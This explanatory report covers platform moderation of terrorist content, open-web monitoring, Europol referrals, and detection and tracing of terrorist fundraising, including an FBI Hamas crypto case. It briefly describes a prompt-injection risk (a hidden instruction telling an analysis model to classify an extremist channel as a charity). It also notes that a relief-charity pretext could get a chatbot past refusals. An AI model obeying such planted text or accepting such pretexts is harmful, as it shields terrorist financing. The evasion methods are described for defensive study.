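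Greater accuracy would not have kept either post up, because Meta's rule is to remove references to listed groups when the user's purpose is unclear. The majority pointed out that people in a repressive country may keep captions short because they fear surveillance. It also criticised Meta's rules for allowing calls for violence against listed groups but not against regular armies, which meant Assad's supporters could threaten HTS on Facebook but HTS's supporters could not make similar threats in return.

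From February 2025, Meta let users share al-Sharaa's official statements as president, but it did not announce the change, which became public only through the Board. In *Posts Sharing Speeches in Syrian Conflict* (2025), Meta committed to restoring both posts and considering new exceptions for crises. It declined the Board's request for a formal study of how its rule affects civilians' access to information in wars.

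### Where the bias comes from

Government lists would produce unequal results even if the software made no mistakes. BSR notes that official terrorist lists focus disproportionately on people and organisations that identify as Muslim, and that Meta's list includes the American lists. Hamas governed Gaza, so Palestinians discussing local politics often had to mention a listed group. Meta had no exception for praising Hamas's work in government. The evidence for this cause is strong because the effect follows from the written rules and appears in the Syrian ruling. Unequal results do not prove that the listings are wrong, because some movements may have produced more terrorist groups than others. But civil society organisations told BSR that Meta had left out some violent Israeli extremist groups, which BSR said may amount to discrimination.

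The evidence on training data is weaker. BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect is less common and the reviewers who labelled the examples may have misunderstood it, but it presented this as a possibility for Meta to investigate. Confirming it would require error rates for each dialect on similar posts, and Meta told the Oversight Board that it did not intend to collect and share classifier results by language or region. The difference between Arabic and Hebrew is better documented. In May 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which helps explain why it detected more hostile speech in Arabic and missed more in Hebrew.

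Dialect also matters when people review posts. BSR suspected that Meta was sending Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke other forms of Arabic, whereas Hebrew reviewers were very likely to know both the language and the context. Meta later concluded in an assessment that matching reviewers to dialects would make its decisions on the most serious content more precise. This supports BSR's suspicion but does not show how many errors the old arrangement caused.

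In a crisis, companies may also lower their thresholds for removing posts. After the October 2023 attack, Meta did so for posts from Israel and Gaza, in all languages, under its rules on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. PBS reported that it had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December. In one case, software removed a video of dead and injured Palestinians, including children, near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, then rejected the user's appeal without human review. The Oversight Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed. The change applied to every language, so it would have affected one group more only if that group posted more borderline material, such as footage of casualties.

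Some of the clearest evidence concerns human error and staff shortages. On peak days in May 2021, Meta's caseload reached ten times its usual level. The company had too few Arabic and Hebrew reviewers and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the preceding weeks. A contractor's employee copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, from search results. A second person checking the list might well have caught the mistake.

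### What the systems miss

Removing less would reduce these errors, but it would also leave up more of the material the rules are meant to catch. In May 2021 Meta missed incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas. BSR also found hate speech and incitement against Palestinians, Arab Israelis and Jews. People BSR interviewed described right-wing Israelis using WhatsApp to organise attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis. Groups that track antisemitism reported posts that clearly broke Meta's rules but stayed online. BSR could not verify these groups' data, but concluded that Meta lacked staff with enough cultural knowledge and languages, including smaller European ones.

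Far-right and little-known groups are easy to miss for some of the same reasons. The UN's 1267 list leaves out most white supremacist groups, and language models can miss groups whose names they do not recognise. These are reasons to expect platforms to miss content, but they do not show how much, and BSR found that Meta had no specific metrics for missed content. Users usually find out when a platform deletes their post, but nobody is notified when it misses a threat. The available evidence may therefore overstate how common wrongful removal is relative to missed content.

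Better language coverage could reduce both kinds of error, because reviewers who know a dialect can recognise coded threats and innocent expressions of grief. Narrowing the definition of glorification is a harder choice, because a platform that allows more discussion of listed groups will probably also leave up some praise for them.

### Appeals, archives and exceptions for news

Appeals restore lawful posts, but they work best for people with time, knowledge and outside help. The Syrian Archive recovered hundreds of thousands of videos by dealing directly with YouTube, while Al-Mutez Billah could not appeal at all. Meta also runs a channel for non-governmental organisations and researchers it trusts. According to the Oversight Board, Meta resolved 81% of that channel's cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier.

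The Oversight Board can consider only a tiny share of complaints. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Its influence comes mainly from changing rules, as in the "shaheed" case. European users can also take disputes with Facebook, YouTube and TikTok to Appeals Centre Europe, which the Board's trust created, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024*.

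Penalties can remain harsh in terrorism cases. Since early 2025, Meta has let users avoid a strike for a first offence by completing an educational exercise, but this option excludes glorification of dangerous organisations. Someone whose news report Meta mistakes for glorification would still have to win an appeal to have the strike removed.

An evidence archive is useful even when the platform was right to remove a post, since a propaganda video may also prove a murder. Investigators can examine a stored copy while the video stays out of public view. Meta keeps removed content for one year, which may be too short for a war crimes investigation. In December 2023 the Oversight Board urged Meta to preserve possible evidence for longer and make that evidence easier to access. Meta reported that it was finishing a procedure for doing so.

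Independent archives can keep a video after the platform's retention period ends, but only if they copy it before the platform removes it. Faster detection gives them less time to do so. The Syrian journalist's post was public for less than 15 minutes, and archives cannot copy a video that software blocks at upload.

Exceptions for news depend on how clearly users state their purpose and how well the platform applies its own rules. In 2025 Meta admitted that it had wrongly removed a comment linking to a Wikipedia article about HTS (Meta, *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham*, 2025). Meta's content policy team can grant a newsworthiness allowance to posts that break a rule but serve the public interest. It granted 32 worldwide between June 2023 and June 2024, down from 69 the year before, and none in the months before Assad fell. HTS had controlled Damascus for almost ten months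 by the time the Board ordered Meta to restore the journalist's video.

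## How is terrorist activity found across the open web?

A platform can scan every upload to its own service, but terrorist groups often put the same material on many services at once. Finding the other copies takes open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws on public pages, open channels and search results. An outside investigator sees less of each service than the company that runs it does, but can follow a link from one company's service to another's.

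### From a known channel to a checked file

Suppose an analyst knows from an earlier case that the Meridian Brigade runs an open channel on a messaging app. Most posts there are short announcements with links to videos stored elsewhere, because the app may close the channel at any time. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, calls such channels "beacons" and the sites that hold the files "content stores". He also lists "aggregators", which gather links in one place, and "circumventors", which help users get around blocks.

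The analyst runs a scraper, a program that opens pages and copies their contents. Tech Against Terrorism's *TCAP Transparency Report 2021 2022* explains that the organisation's scrapers save a channel's description, its posts and their dates, and its subscribers' names. A script then picks out links to other sites. If one leads to another Brigade channel, the analyst adds that channel to the list and repeats the process. This finds only material that known channels lead to, so analysts also search by keyword.

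Software then transcribes speech, translates the text and extracts names, places and symbols. It may also find payment details, which help trace fundraising. Translation can hide a match because one Arabic name may have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so the analyst needs to keep the original text.

Software looks for accounts that may be working together by comparing what they share. If one account has posted 20 links and another 15, and 12 links appear in both sets, the two have posted 23 different links in total, so their overlap is 12 ÷ 23, or 52%. That overlap means little if the 12 links lead to a popular news site, so a better method gives more weight to links that few other accounts have posted. Even this method can mislead, because a monitoring group that reposts every Brigade video as a warning would overlap heavily with the Brigade's supporters.

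An analyst who can check 200 items a day and has 1,000 waiting must rank them. Possible threats to life should come first and copies of familiar videos last. To verify a new video, the analyst looks for signs of who made it. Anyone can copy a logo, so it helps to know whether one of the group's established channels released the video. The analyst then saves the file, its address, the surrounding page and the time of collection, and computes a cryptographic hash of the file so that any later change to it can be detected.

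### The Terrorist Content Analytics Platform

Tech Against Terrorism follows similar steps in its Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), which it launched in November 2020 with support from the Canadian government. Its analysts check every item that they or the scrapers find. Under the 2022 rules, they submitted an item only if they could attribute it to a group or attacker on the TCAP's list. An official Brigade video would qualify if the list included the Brigade, but the man's own photograph of its flag might not.

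The TCAP's list draws on the terrorist lists of democratic governments and international bodies, so it is broader than the UN's 1267 list. It includes far-right groups such as Atomwaffen Division, and also covers manifestos and livestreams by several attackers, including the Christchurch gunman, after New Zealand's censors banned the material. Even so, only 5% of the links that analysts submitted in the year to November 2022 led to far-right content. A GIFCT working group (2021) used the list as its guide to what counts as terrorist content, but accepted that government lists are far from a perfect basis.

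When an analyst submits an item, the system hashes it, archives a copy and emails the platform. The email contains the link, the name of the group and a warning if the content is graphic or includes personal information. If the platform has not registered for alerts, staff look for a contact address and write to it. The platform decides what to do, and the system keeps checking whether the link still works. Tech Against Terrorism also uses the TCAP to assess threats to life and to alert police to imminent ones.

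In the year to November 2022, the TCAP sent 10,174 alerts to 57 companies, and 82% of the items later went offline. Some may have gone offline for other reasons, such as the uploader deleting the file. The share was 84% for Islamist material and 61% for far-right material. The two kinds of material were mostly on different types of service, but that does not seem to explain the gap. Archiving sites removed 48% of the Islamist items and 12% of the far-right ones. Messaging services removed 88% of the Islamist items, based on only 24 alerts, and 67% of the far-right ones. Fewer governments have listed far-right groups, which may make some companies less willing to act.

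Companies disputed alerts 36 times that year, always because the TCAP had wrongly recorded whether an item was still online. None disputed that an item was terrorist content. This may be because the analysts checked carefully, but a company that ignored an alert or deleted the item without looking at it would also have had no reason to object.

Hadley reports in *Disrupting Terrorism Online in 2024* that the TCAP had identified more than 55,000 links and sent more than 34,000 alerts by the end of 2024. It covered 54 groups and individuals, including Hamas and Hizballah, which it added that year.

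Tech Against Terrorism's *Beyond 10,000 URLs* reports that in autumn 2025 a small team at the organisation found 10,000 links to terrorist content in 30 days, nearly a fifth as many as the TCAP had recorded in its first four years. The team used keyword searches followed by expert checks, and found most of the material on social media and archiving sites. When the organisation published the results, 26.3% of the links were still online, compared with 16% of those in the 2022 report. The higher share does not prove that companies have become slower to remove content, because they may have had less time to respond and the mix of services had changed.

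Tech Against Terrorism's search shows that much larger companies had left up a great deal of material that outsiders could find with ordinary searches. The organization also concluded that there was "no maximum" to what it could find, and asked governments for more money. The search stopped at 10,000, so it cannot establish that there was no maximum.

Decentralised services spread files across many computers, so there may be no single company that can act on an alert and delete every copy. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, cites an analysis of TCAP data from August 2022 that found that 14% of Islamic State propaganda was on such services.

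### Europol's referral unit and PERCI

Europol, the EU's police agency, has run an Internet Referral Unit since July 2015, which tries to get terrorist material removed and to identify the people spreading it. According to Europol's *2023 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2025), its experts assess each item by hand against the terrorist offences in EU law and save it in a library for police. They then send the platform a referral with the link and their reasons.

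In 2023 the unit judged 16,082 items on 133 platforms suitable for referral. For jihadist material, it prioritised Islamic State, al-Qaeda and Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. The UN and several governments have since taken Hayat Tahrir al-Sham off their lists, so anyone reusing old links or hashes needs to check them against current law.

The unit assessed 233,575 items in its first decade and decided to refer 217,495 of them (93%), according to a 2025 Europol brochure. That percentage does not measure accuracy, because the same experts chose which items to assess and decided whether they qualified.

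National authorities use the PERCI system to send referrals and removal orders to companies and to scrutinise cross-border removal orders. Europol launched it in July 2023, at a cost of about six million euros according to heise's *Combating terrorism*. By the end of that year, authorities had used it to send 35,164 referrals and 329 removal orders, or about 107 referrals for every order.

In Germany, referrals appear to be replacing some removal orders. The federal police issued 245 removal orders in 2025, down from 482 in 2024. Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) attributes the fall to companies removing more material after a referral. Heise's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that companies failed to carry out 0.8% of the 2025 orders, or about two, and that 203 of the orders went to companies outside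 Germany.

Europol also organises Referral Action Days, on which police from several countries refer material on one theme or platform. Recent ones show how widely the unit now searches:

- In November 2025, police referred about 5,400 links to jihadist content and 1,070 to violent right-wing content on gaming and related platforms, according to MCAC's *Europol and partner countries combat online radicalisation on gaming platforms*.
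- In March 2026, an action against audio propaganda covered 17,298 links on 40 platforms, as World Border Congress' *Europol coordinates largest referral action targeting terrorist audio propaganda* reports.
- In June and July 2026, investigators from nine countries referred about 4,340 links connected with The Com, a network that Europol (2026) describes as nihilistic and violent.

The EU listed Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) as a terrorist organisation on 19 February 2026. Europol then led another action, against 14,200 posts linked to the IRGC, according to Albanian Daily News' *EU Targets Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Propaganda Ecosystem in an Online Crackdown*.

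The Brussels Times' *Europol flags 17,000 terrorist propaganda links in largest audio crackdown* (2026) reports that companies had removed 77% of the audio material by mid-March. The rest may include items that companies judged acceptable and items they had not yet reviewed.

Removing a channel can also harm an investigation, because police may be watching it to find out who runs it. Luxembourg Police's *Europol coordinates largest referral action targeting terrorist audio propaganda* (2026) describes extensive checks before the March action to ensure referrals would not interfere with open cases. A private organisation that sends alerts may not know which channels the police are watching.

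### What commercial monitoring products claim

Police forces and companies also buy social-media intelligence products. Vendors typically say these products can search many platforms at once, identify who runs an account, measure the sentiment of posts and give people or groups a risk score. Vendors rarely publish error rates, and independent tests of whole products are scarce.

Claims about coverage are the easiest to check. "Covering" a platform could mean receiving every public post or copying a few hundred pages a week. A buyer could measure recall on a sample by choosing 100 public posts from different platforms and languages and counting how many the product finds within a day, although a vendor that knew the list in advance could prepare for it.

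Claims about identity need more care because a search with a very low error rate can still return mostly wrong people. Suppose a product compares the photograph on an anonymous account with ten million public profiles and wrongly matches one unrelated profile in a million. The vendor could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 0.0001%, but the search would return about ten wrong people and, at best, the right one. If the account's owner has no public profile, every match would be wrong.

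Sentiment is a poor guide to support for terrorism. "They murdered children and I hate them" is strongly negative and "May God reward our heroes" is positive, but only the second might be praising an attack. The software must also identify whom the writer is talking about.

A risk score combines such signals, often with the accounts a person follows, which can raise the scores of reporters as well as supporters. To test whether a score predicts violence, a vendor would need to know what the people it scored did later. Attacks are so rare that a sample of 100,000 users might well contain no attackers. A vendor can more easily show that its scores agree with analysts' opinions, but this is much weaker evidence. The difference matters most when governments use the scores to decide whom to investigate.

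### What language models have changed

Language models have made collecting and sorting material much faster. In 2022, for about two-thirds of the links they submitted, the TCAP's staff could not tell whether the link led to personal information, partly because they could not accurately translate some languages. A current model can translate a post, read the text in an image, list the people named and summarise the result in one step. Each task used to need separate software or a specialist.

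The audio recordings in Europol's March action ran to more than 1,100 hours. One person would need over six months to hear them all, listening eight hours each working day. Software can produce a searchable transcript far sooner, but singing is harder to transcribe than speech, and the material included religious chants. Someone who knows the language still has to check the important passages.

Tech Against Terrorism has used language models in two parts of its work. Hadley reports that it developed one to identify and classify content for TCAP alerts, but gives no error rate. Tech Against Terrorism's *Trusted Flagger Platform* describes a service through which approved outsiders can send removal requests to more than 125 platforms. The service uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to help check whether reported content is still online, with a stated accuracy of over 97%. At that accuracy,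 even this fairly simple task could produce up to 300 wrong answers for every 10,000 links, which would shift the share recorded as online by up to three percentage points if all the errors went in the same direction.

Models can also produce false information. A model asked to list every Brigade channel might give a plausible address that has never existed, or it might describe two men as brothers because they share a surname. Software can catch a false address by trying to open it. To catch a false family link, an analyst needs to see the saved page behind each claim and judge whether it supports the claim. A channel's owners may also try to mislead the model, for example by hiding an instruction on a page to classify the channel as a charity.

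### Wrong people, staged groups and lost access

When analysts identify the wrong person, they have often followed a real clue. For example, the Brigade's fundraiser might use a photograph taken from a stranger's profile, and an image search would then lead to the stranger. A matching username would add little evidence if the fundraiser had copied that too. The analyst needs evidence from a separate source, such as a phone number the fundraiser has used elsewhere.

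A group can also stage its online presence. In 2026 a group calling itself the Islamic Movement of Companions of the Right claimed a series of antisemitic attacks in Europe, including an arson attack on four Jewish community ambulances in London. Tech Against Terrorism's *Listing Is Not Disruption* (2026) concludes that the group was an invented brand, not a real movement. British ministers say that the IRGC's Quds Force almost certainly directed its operatives. The campaign's organisers recruited and paid local criminals and publicised their attacks in videos on Telegram. Software that grouped accounts by the videos they shared could have found this publicity, but its results might have made the hired attackers look like believers and failed to show the state behind them.

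US prosecutors have charged an Iraqi militia commander with directing the campaign. They say he tried to pay an undercover FBI agent to attack American targets, and their case relies on that operation and an informant's recordings. Tech Against Terrorism sees this as a sign that governments neglect online investigation. However, prosecutors choose which evidence to include in a criminal complaint, so this one may leave out online work that helped investigators find the suspect. The case does show that public posts may not be enough to identify who is giving the orders.

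All of this work depends on access that platforms can withdraw by requiring a login, blocking scrapers or charging for data. In August 2024, for example, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers had used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Without stable access, an analyst who finds fewer links one month cannot easily tell whether a group has posted less or the scraper has stopped working. Tech Against Terrorism wants platforms to give verified counter-terrorism researchers access to data.

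## How is terrorist fundraising found online?

Investigators find terrorist fundraising by connecting an appeal for money with the payments it brings in. This is difficult because a platform usually holds the appeal, while a bank or cryptocurrency exchange holds the payment records. *Detecting and Disrupting Terrorist Financing Activity* (June 2026), published by FATF, which sets international standards in this field, describes how fundraisers use social media, messaging apps and streaming platforms.

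### How fundraisers ask for money

Many terrorist fundraising appeals claim to be for humanitarian relief. They ask for small donations, often from emigrant communities, and tend to appear during wars and disasters, when genuine charities are making similar requests. An organiser may post an appeal publicly, then move interested people to an encrypted chat and give them the payment details there. The platform that hosted the post may have only a photograph of blankets and an invitation to get in touch.

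The FATF also describes these methods:

| Method | How it works | Why it is hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Livestream tips | Viewers send money or virtual gifts during a broadcast | The platform may combine many viewers' payments into one payout |
| QR codes | The appeal shows the payment address as a picture | A text search misses it |
| Rotating wallets | The organiser keeps changing the cryptocurrency address | Blocking one address does not block the next |
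| Disguised sales | Supporters buy goods or event tickets | The payment looks like an ordinary purchase |
| Coded wording | Emojis, numbers or slang stand for a request | A reviewer has to know the code |
| Purchases in kind | Organisers spend donations on food, fuel or equipment for the group | The group itself may receive no money |

The list does not show which methods raise the most money. Outsiders cannot work this out because FATF (2026) shares the case studies behind the paper only with public authorities.

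Fewer than 30% of the jurisdictions that contributed to the paper cover this kind of fundraising in their national risk assessments. Of those that do, 38% rate the risk as moderate. Jurisdictions in conflict zones or facing active terrorist threats generally report a high or very high risk. A government that leaves the subject out may not have investigated it, so the omission doesn't show that the risk is low.

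The FATF also found that platforms mostly enforce against terrorist content and are still developing their methods for detecting financing. A classifier trained on flags and slogans would probably give the photograph of blankets a low score. *Closing the Enforcement Gap* (Rousselle, 2025) suggests that platforms also look for wallet addresses and donation links that recur across accounts. This could reveal a campaign with harmless wording, but it could also flag a genuine charity whose supporters share its donation link many times.

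Language models could help fundraisers write more appeals and adapt them to different audiences. Blazakis (2026), in *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, found few confirmed cases of terrorists using AI directly to raise money. Chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused his request for material to help Hamas raise funds. Blazakis acknowledges that a real fundraiser would probably pose as a relief organisation, which would give a chatbot much less reason to refuse.

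### When a platform has the duties of a financial firm

Rules against money laundering and terrorist financing require banks and similar firms to identify their customers, monitor payments and report suspicions. The FATF's standards do not place these duties on social media, messaging and streaming companies as a sector, but an individual company can still have them because of the services it offers.

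If an app only displays a licensed payment firm's service, the duties fall mainly on the firm. The app may have secondary duties, depending on how much control or benefit it keeps. If the app itself holds, transfers or exchanges users' money, or materially influences such a service, it may count as a financial institution or a virtual asset service provider, the FATF's term for businesses such as cryptocurrency exchanges.

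Suppose a supporter of the Meridian Brigade, the fictional armed group from earlier examples, asks for tips during a livestream. If viewers pay through a link to an outside payment firm, that firm must monitor the payments. If the streaming company sells tokens, keeps users' balances and pays out the proceeds, it may have to monitor payments itself. A company that chooses the payment partner, designs the tip button and takes a commission is harder to classify, because the FATF does not define "materially influences" precisely. The FATF asks governments to clarify which services its standards cover.

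### From an appeal to a report

Suppose the payment firm has closed the Brigade's fundraising page. A new account called Valley Winter Relief posts a photograph of children in the snow. The post does not mention the Brigade, and it links to an open chat with details of how to donate. An investigation might then proceed as follows:

1. **Find the post.** An intelligence vendor's software flags the account because it keeps sharing links from the Brigade's channel. An analyst opens the chat and finds a QR code.
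2. **Extract the address.** Software converts the code to text and recognises a Bitcoin address by its format. The analyst saves the page, which is the evidence connecting the address with the appeal. Over three weeks the organiser posts two more addresses. Call the three addresses A, B and C.
3. **Group the addresses.** Bitcoin's blockchain, a public record of every transaction, shows one payment of 0.012 bitcoin from A and 0.009 from B together. A later payment combines 0.004 from B with 0.011 from C. The software concludes that one person or organisation controls all three addresses.
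4. **Follow the money.** Ignoring fees, all 0.036 bitcoin goes to address D and then to address E. The tracing company has labelled E as belonging to an exchange. Such companies build their labels partly by making small deposits at exchanges and watching where the money moves.
5. **Identify the customer.** The blockchain contains no names, but the exchange knows which customer uses E and should have checked that person's identity. Police need legal authority to demand the name. The vendor cannot demand it, but can warn the exchange.
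6. **File a report.** The exchange sends the financial intelligence unit a suspicious transaction report with the customer's name, the payments, the saved appeal and the reasons for suspicion.

The unit finds that the customer's telephone number matches that of the man who collected euros for the Brigade's earlier page. Without this match, the case against the customer would be much weaker, because D and E might belong to a currency dealer who bought the bitcoin from the organiser for cash and knew nothing about the appeal.

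### How tracing software groups addresses

The software grouped addresses A, B and C by a rule called common-input ownership. A Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and spending from each one requires its own secret key. If a payment draws on A and B, the rule assumes that one person or organisation holds both keys. Another payment draws on B and C, so the software also groups A with C, even though those two never appeared in the same payment.

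The rule fails when several people make a payment together. In a CoinJoin, a privacy technique, unrelated users combine their money in one transaction and receive it at new addresses. If the organiser and nine strangers did this, the rule would treat all ten as one owner. Software can often recognise a CoinJoin because many of the amounts paid out are identical. A PayJoin, in which the payer and the recipient both contribute money, is harder to recognise because it can look like any other payment.

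One mistake can mislabel many addresses because the software combines whole groups. If it wrongly connects a fundraiser's address with one address in a group of 50,000, it may label all 50,000 as the fundraiser's.

A second rule is used to identify change. Bitcoin users spend each amount they have received as a whole, like a banknote. If D's owner received 0.036 bitcoin in one payment and sends 0.02 to an exchange, the other 0.016 normally returns to the owner, often at a new address. Software picks out the likely change address by looking for one that has no history and received an amount that is not a round number. If the recipient's address is also new and neither amount is round, the software may choose the wrong address and trace a stranger's money.

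Common-input ownership helps little on networks such as Ethereum and Tron, where an ordinary transfer has only one sending address. Investigators there look for other connections, such as several wallets whose transaction fees are funded from the same source. A shared source can also mislead, because an exchange may supply fee money to thousands of unrelated customers.

Exchanges and money-transfer firms also make money harder to trace because they pool customers' funds, so the blockchain alone does not show which deposit led to which withdrawal. In 2025 the US government brought a forfeiture action over about $2 million in cryptocurrency connected with BuyCash, a money-transfer firm in Gaza. The Justice Department alleges that people used BuyCash to put money into exchange accounts and private wallets, hiding their support for groups including Hamas. If a customer pays such a firm in cash,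 investigators need its records or a witness to find out who paid.

Rousselle reports that tracing companies use machine learning to group addresses, follow money that has been split up, and choose leads for investigators. The companies rarely disclose which of these tools they used in a particular case, so it is hard to tell how much machine learning adds to the simpler rules.

### How banks and payment firms monitor transactions

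Many donations go through bank accounts and cards. Banks and payment firms check these payments with transaction monitoring, which is software that searches for suspicious patterns. The simplest systems use fixed rules, such as flagging any personal account that receives at least 20 payments of under €50 from different people within a week. This rule would flag the man collecting for the Brigade if his forty donations arrived evenly over two weeks, but it would also flag a football coach collecting for a trip. Because the rule is fixed, an organiser who learns of it can split the donations between two accounts to avoid it.

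Anomaly detection looks for activity that is unusual for a customer or for similar customers. Suppose a customer normally receives two payments a week, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A week with 20 payments is (20 − 2) ÷ 1.5, or 12 standard deviations, above the customer's average. This method needs no examples of terrorist financing, but the unusual behaviour it finds may not be criminal. It would also probably miss an attacker who buys a knife with ordinary wages.

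Graph models represent accounts as points and payments as lines between them, and may add lines for shared telephone numbers or devices. A graph neural network describes each account by a set of numbers, such as its age and average payment, then updates them using the numbers of directly connected accounts. After two rounds, an account's numbers also reflect accounts two links away. If a man collects donations and passes them to somebody the bank has already reported, his risk score might therefore rise. His landlord's score might also rise, because rent payments link their accounts.

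Each bank also sees only part of the network. If forty donors use forty banks, each donor's bank sees one small payment, and only the recipient's bank sees the pattern.

Developers have few known cases on which to train a model. Terrorist financing is rare, payments for it often look ordinary, and a conviction may come years later. Banks often don't find out whether their reports of suspicious activity helped to uncover a crime. They can train a model on those reports, but the reports record suspicion rather than proven guilt, so the model learns to repeat earlier analysts' judgments, including their mistakes. Privacy and secrecy rules also make it hard for banks to pool examples.

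The shortage of confirmed cases also makes testing difficult. Suppose a bank with ten million customers has 20 confirmed cases and keeps five for the test. If the model finds four, its recall is 80%, but one more miss would reduce it to 60%.

### Research tools: Cut the Cord

Some researchers have tried to combine payment records with online material. Cut the Cord, an EU-funded project, designed connected tools for police and financial investigators. Its crawlers collect text from social media, ordinary websites and the dark web. Another tool picks out names in 11 languages and wallet addresses for four cryptocurrencies.

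The project's social network tool groups users who interact often, then looks for influential people in each group. One measure it uses, betweenness centrality, is high for someone who lies on many of the shortest chains of contacts between other members. That person might be an organiser passing payment details between two chats, or a journalist in contact with both.

Separate tools follow bank and cryptocurrency payments, and a graph neural network searches the combined data for suspicious patterns as the data change over time. The project also uses change-point detection, which finds dates when an account's activity shifts. If Valley Winter Relief went from three donations a day to 30, an investigator could check whether the increase began when somebody posted the appeal. An honest charity might see a similar increase after news of a snowstorm.

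Cut the Cord also planned a blockchain-based record of who had handled each piece of evidence. This could help a court detect whether anyone had altered a file after it was entered in the record, but it could not establish that the original was genuine.

The developers expect faster and more accurate detection, but their description of the system gives no recall, precision or false positive rate, and no comparison with investigators' existing methods. The claims for A3ML, a programme against money laundering run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, are also expectations and aims, not measured results. Rousselle regards it as a potential turning point, largely because of DARPA's record in other fields. The programme aims to build models that adapt as launderers change their methods, and its manager wants to make laundering too expensive to continue.

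### The US seizures of August 2020

In August 2020, the US Justice Department announced in *Global Disruption of Three Terror Finance Cyber-Enabled Campaigns* that the government had seized millions of dollars, more than 300 cryptocurrency accounts, four websites and four Facebook pages. It linked them to al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the al-Qassam Brigades, Hamas's military wing.

The Qassam Brigades asked for bitcoin on social media in early 2019 and then on their own websites, which generated a separate address for each donor. They boasted that nobody could trace the donations. Federal agents traced and seized 150 accounts that had laundered money to and from the group, and the tracing company Chainalysis assisted the investigation. With a court's permission, agents also took over the websites and secretly ran one of them. People who tried to donate through it sent their bitcoin to government-controlled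 wallets.

The al-Qaeda investigation relied partly on undercover agents. The administrator of a supposed Syrian charity discussed the price of surface-to-air missiles with them. In the Islamic State case, prosecutors alleged that a man who helped the group ran a website selling fake protective masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The case did not involve donations, so software looking for donation appeals would probably have missed it.

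The government still had to prove the allegations in the announcement. Hamas stopped accepting bitcoin donations in April 2023, citing donors' safety, according to *U.S. Crackdown on Hamas Virtual Currency Sheds Light on Turkey’s Role* by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group. Hamas continued to raise money in other ways.

### The FBI's Hamas case of 2025 and 2026

A later investigation of the Qassam Brigades began with an informant, who told an FBI agent on 6 February 2025 about a post on the messaging app Telegram, according to the Journal's *FBI Albuquerque, federal prosecutors seize cryptocurrency allegedly meant for Hamas*. The post asked supporters who wanted to donate to contact an email address. The informant wrote to the address four days later and received instructions within hours. A second informant provided seven more places to send money.

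The instructions asked for USDT, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar, on the Tron network. Edelson (2026) adds in *ה-FBI חדר לרשת של חמאס* (Hebrew for "The FBI penetrated Hamas's network") that the organisers told donors to enter false details about the recipient and to avoid sending money directly from the exchange Binance. They also said each wallet address was for a single transfer.

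One address received several deposits totalling 25,211 USDT between 11 and 21 February. The Middle East Forum reports that about 94% of this went to a wallet connected with the Brigades' main operational wallet. The operational wallet had received about 1.57 million USDT since late October 2024. Edelson reports that investigators noticed many donation wallets had received their fee money from the same source. The FBI could combine these clues to connect wallets even though the organisers kept changing the addresses.

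Tracing led to Binance, whose records identified two customers who had received a total of 122,800 USDT from the operational wallet. The FBI agent believed they were financiers for the network. The agent did not ask BTCTurk, a Turkish exchange, for records because the exchange might have warned its customers. Binance froze some accounts on its own initiative.

The FBI also asked Tether, the company that issues USDT and can freeze it at any address, to block about $90,000. According to *Hamas Emptied Cryptocurrency Addresses After FBI Requested Freeze*, Tether took nearly two days, and by then less than $3,000 remained. This is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's March 2025 announcement that it had seized $201,400, including about $89,900 at cryptocurrency addresses. The government may have frozen some of the money after it moved. A two-day delay in freezing money limits the usefulness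 of software that can trace a payment in minutes.

The government published its first seizure warrant in March 2025, apparently before charging anyone. Two people familiar with the system told Source NM, a non-profit news organisation, that this was unusual. Edelson reports that the organisers then switched to more complicated routes, including transfers between Tron and another network. Publishing the warrant may therefore have made the next part of the investigation harder.

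The FBI obtained two more warrants for cryptocurrency, in June and October 2025, and court orders in July and August 2026 to take over websites and servers. In September 2026 the government announced it had seized more than $560,000 in total, including the money from March 2025. The FBI estimates that the network had received more than $3 million by November 2025, so the government recovered less than a fifth. The organisers were still sending donation instructions in February 2026.

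The FBI used its control of the servers to intercept donations and collect information on thousands of people who had contacted Hamas about giving money. Fox Business' *DOJ seizes $560K in cryptocurrency allegedly intended for Hamas* reports that informants also helped identify the servers. Crowdfund Insider's *FBI Seizes $560,000 in Crypto and Donor Records* notes that the donor records may or may not lead to further cases.

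Informants found the Hamas fundraising appeal on Telegram and obtained the wallet addresses. Blockchain analysis helped the FBI connect the wallets and follow the money to exchanges, which supplied customers' names, and judges authorised the seizures. Tucker (2026), in *FBI seizes over $560,000 in crypto meant to fund Hamas*, describes the discovery of the network and the informant's tip as a major break. A program scanning Telegram might have found the post, but somebody still had to email the organisers to get an address.

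### When a charity hides where the money goes

The FBI's informants could recognise the Hamas appeal because it openly sought support for the Qassam Brigades. In the Justice Department's 2026 complaint, *United States of America v. Mohammad Yousef Hasna*, an FBI agent accuses the director of an international charity of diverting money and goods to Hamas, and of altering photographs and documents so that donors would not know who benefited. The charity's reported annual income rose from about $42 million to $82 million after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023.

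These are allegations, but they show why donation records can be insufficient. A bank would see many people giving to a large charity during a war, but honest charities also receive more donations then, so the increase would not be suspicious in itself. The complaint instead cites the director's alleged dealings with a senior Hamas leader and his posts honouring Hamas fighters.

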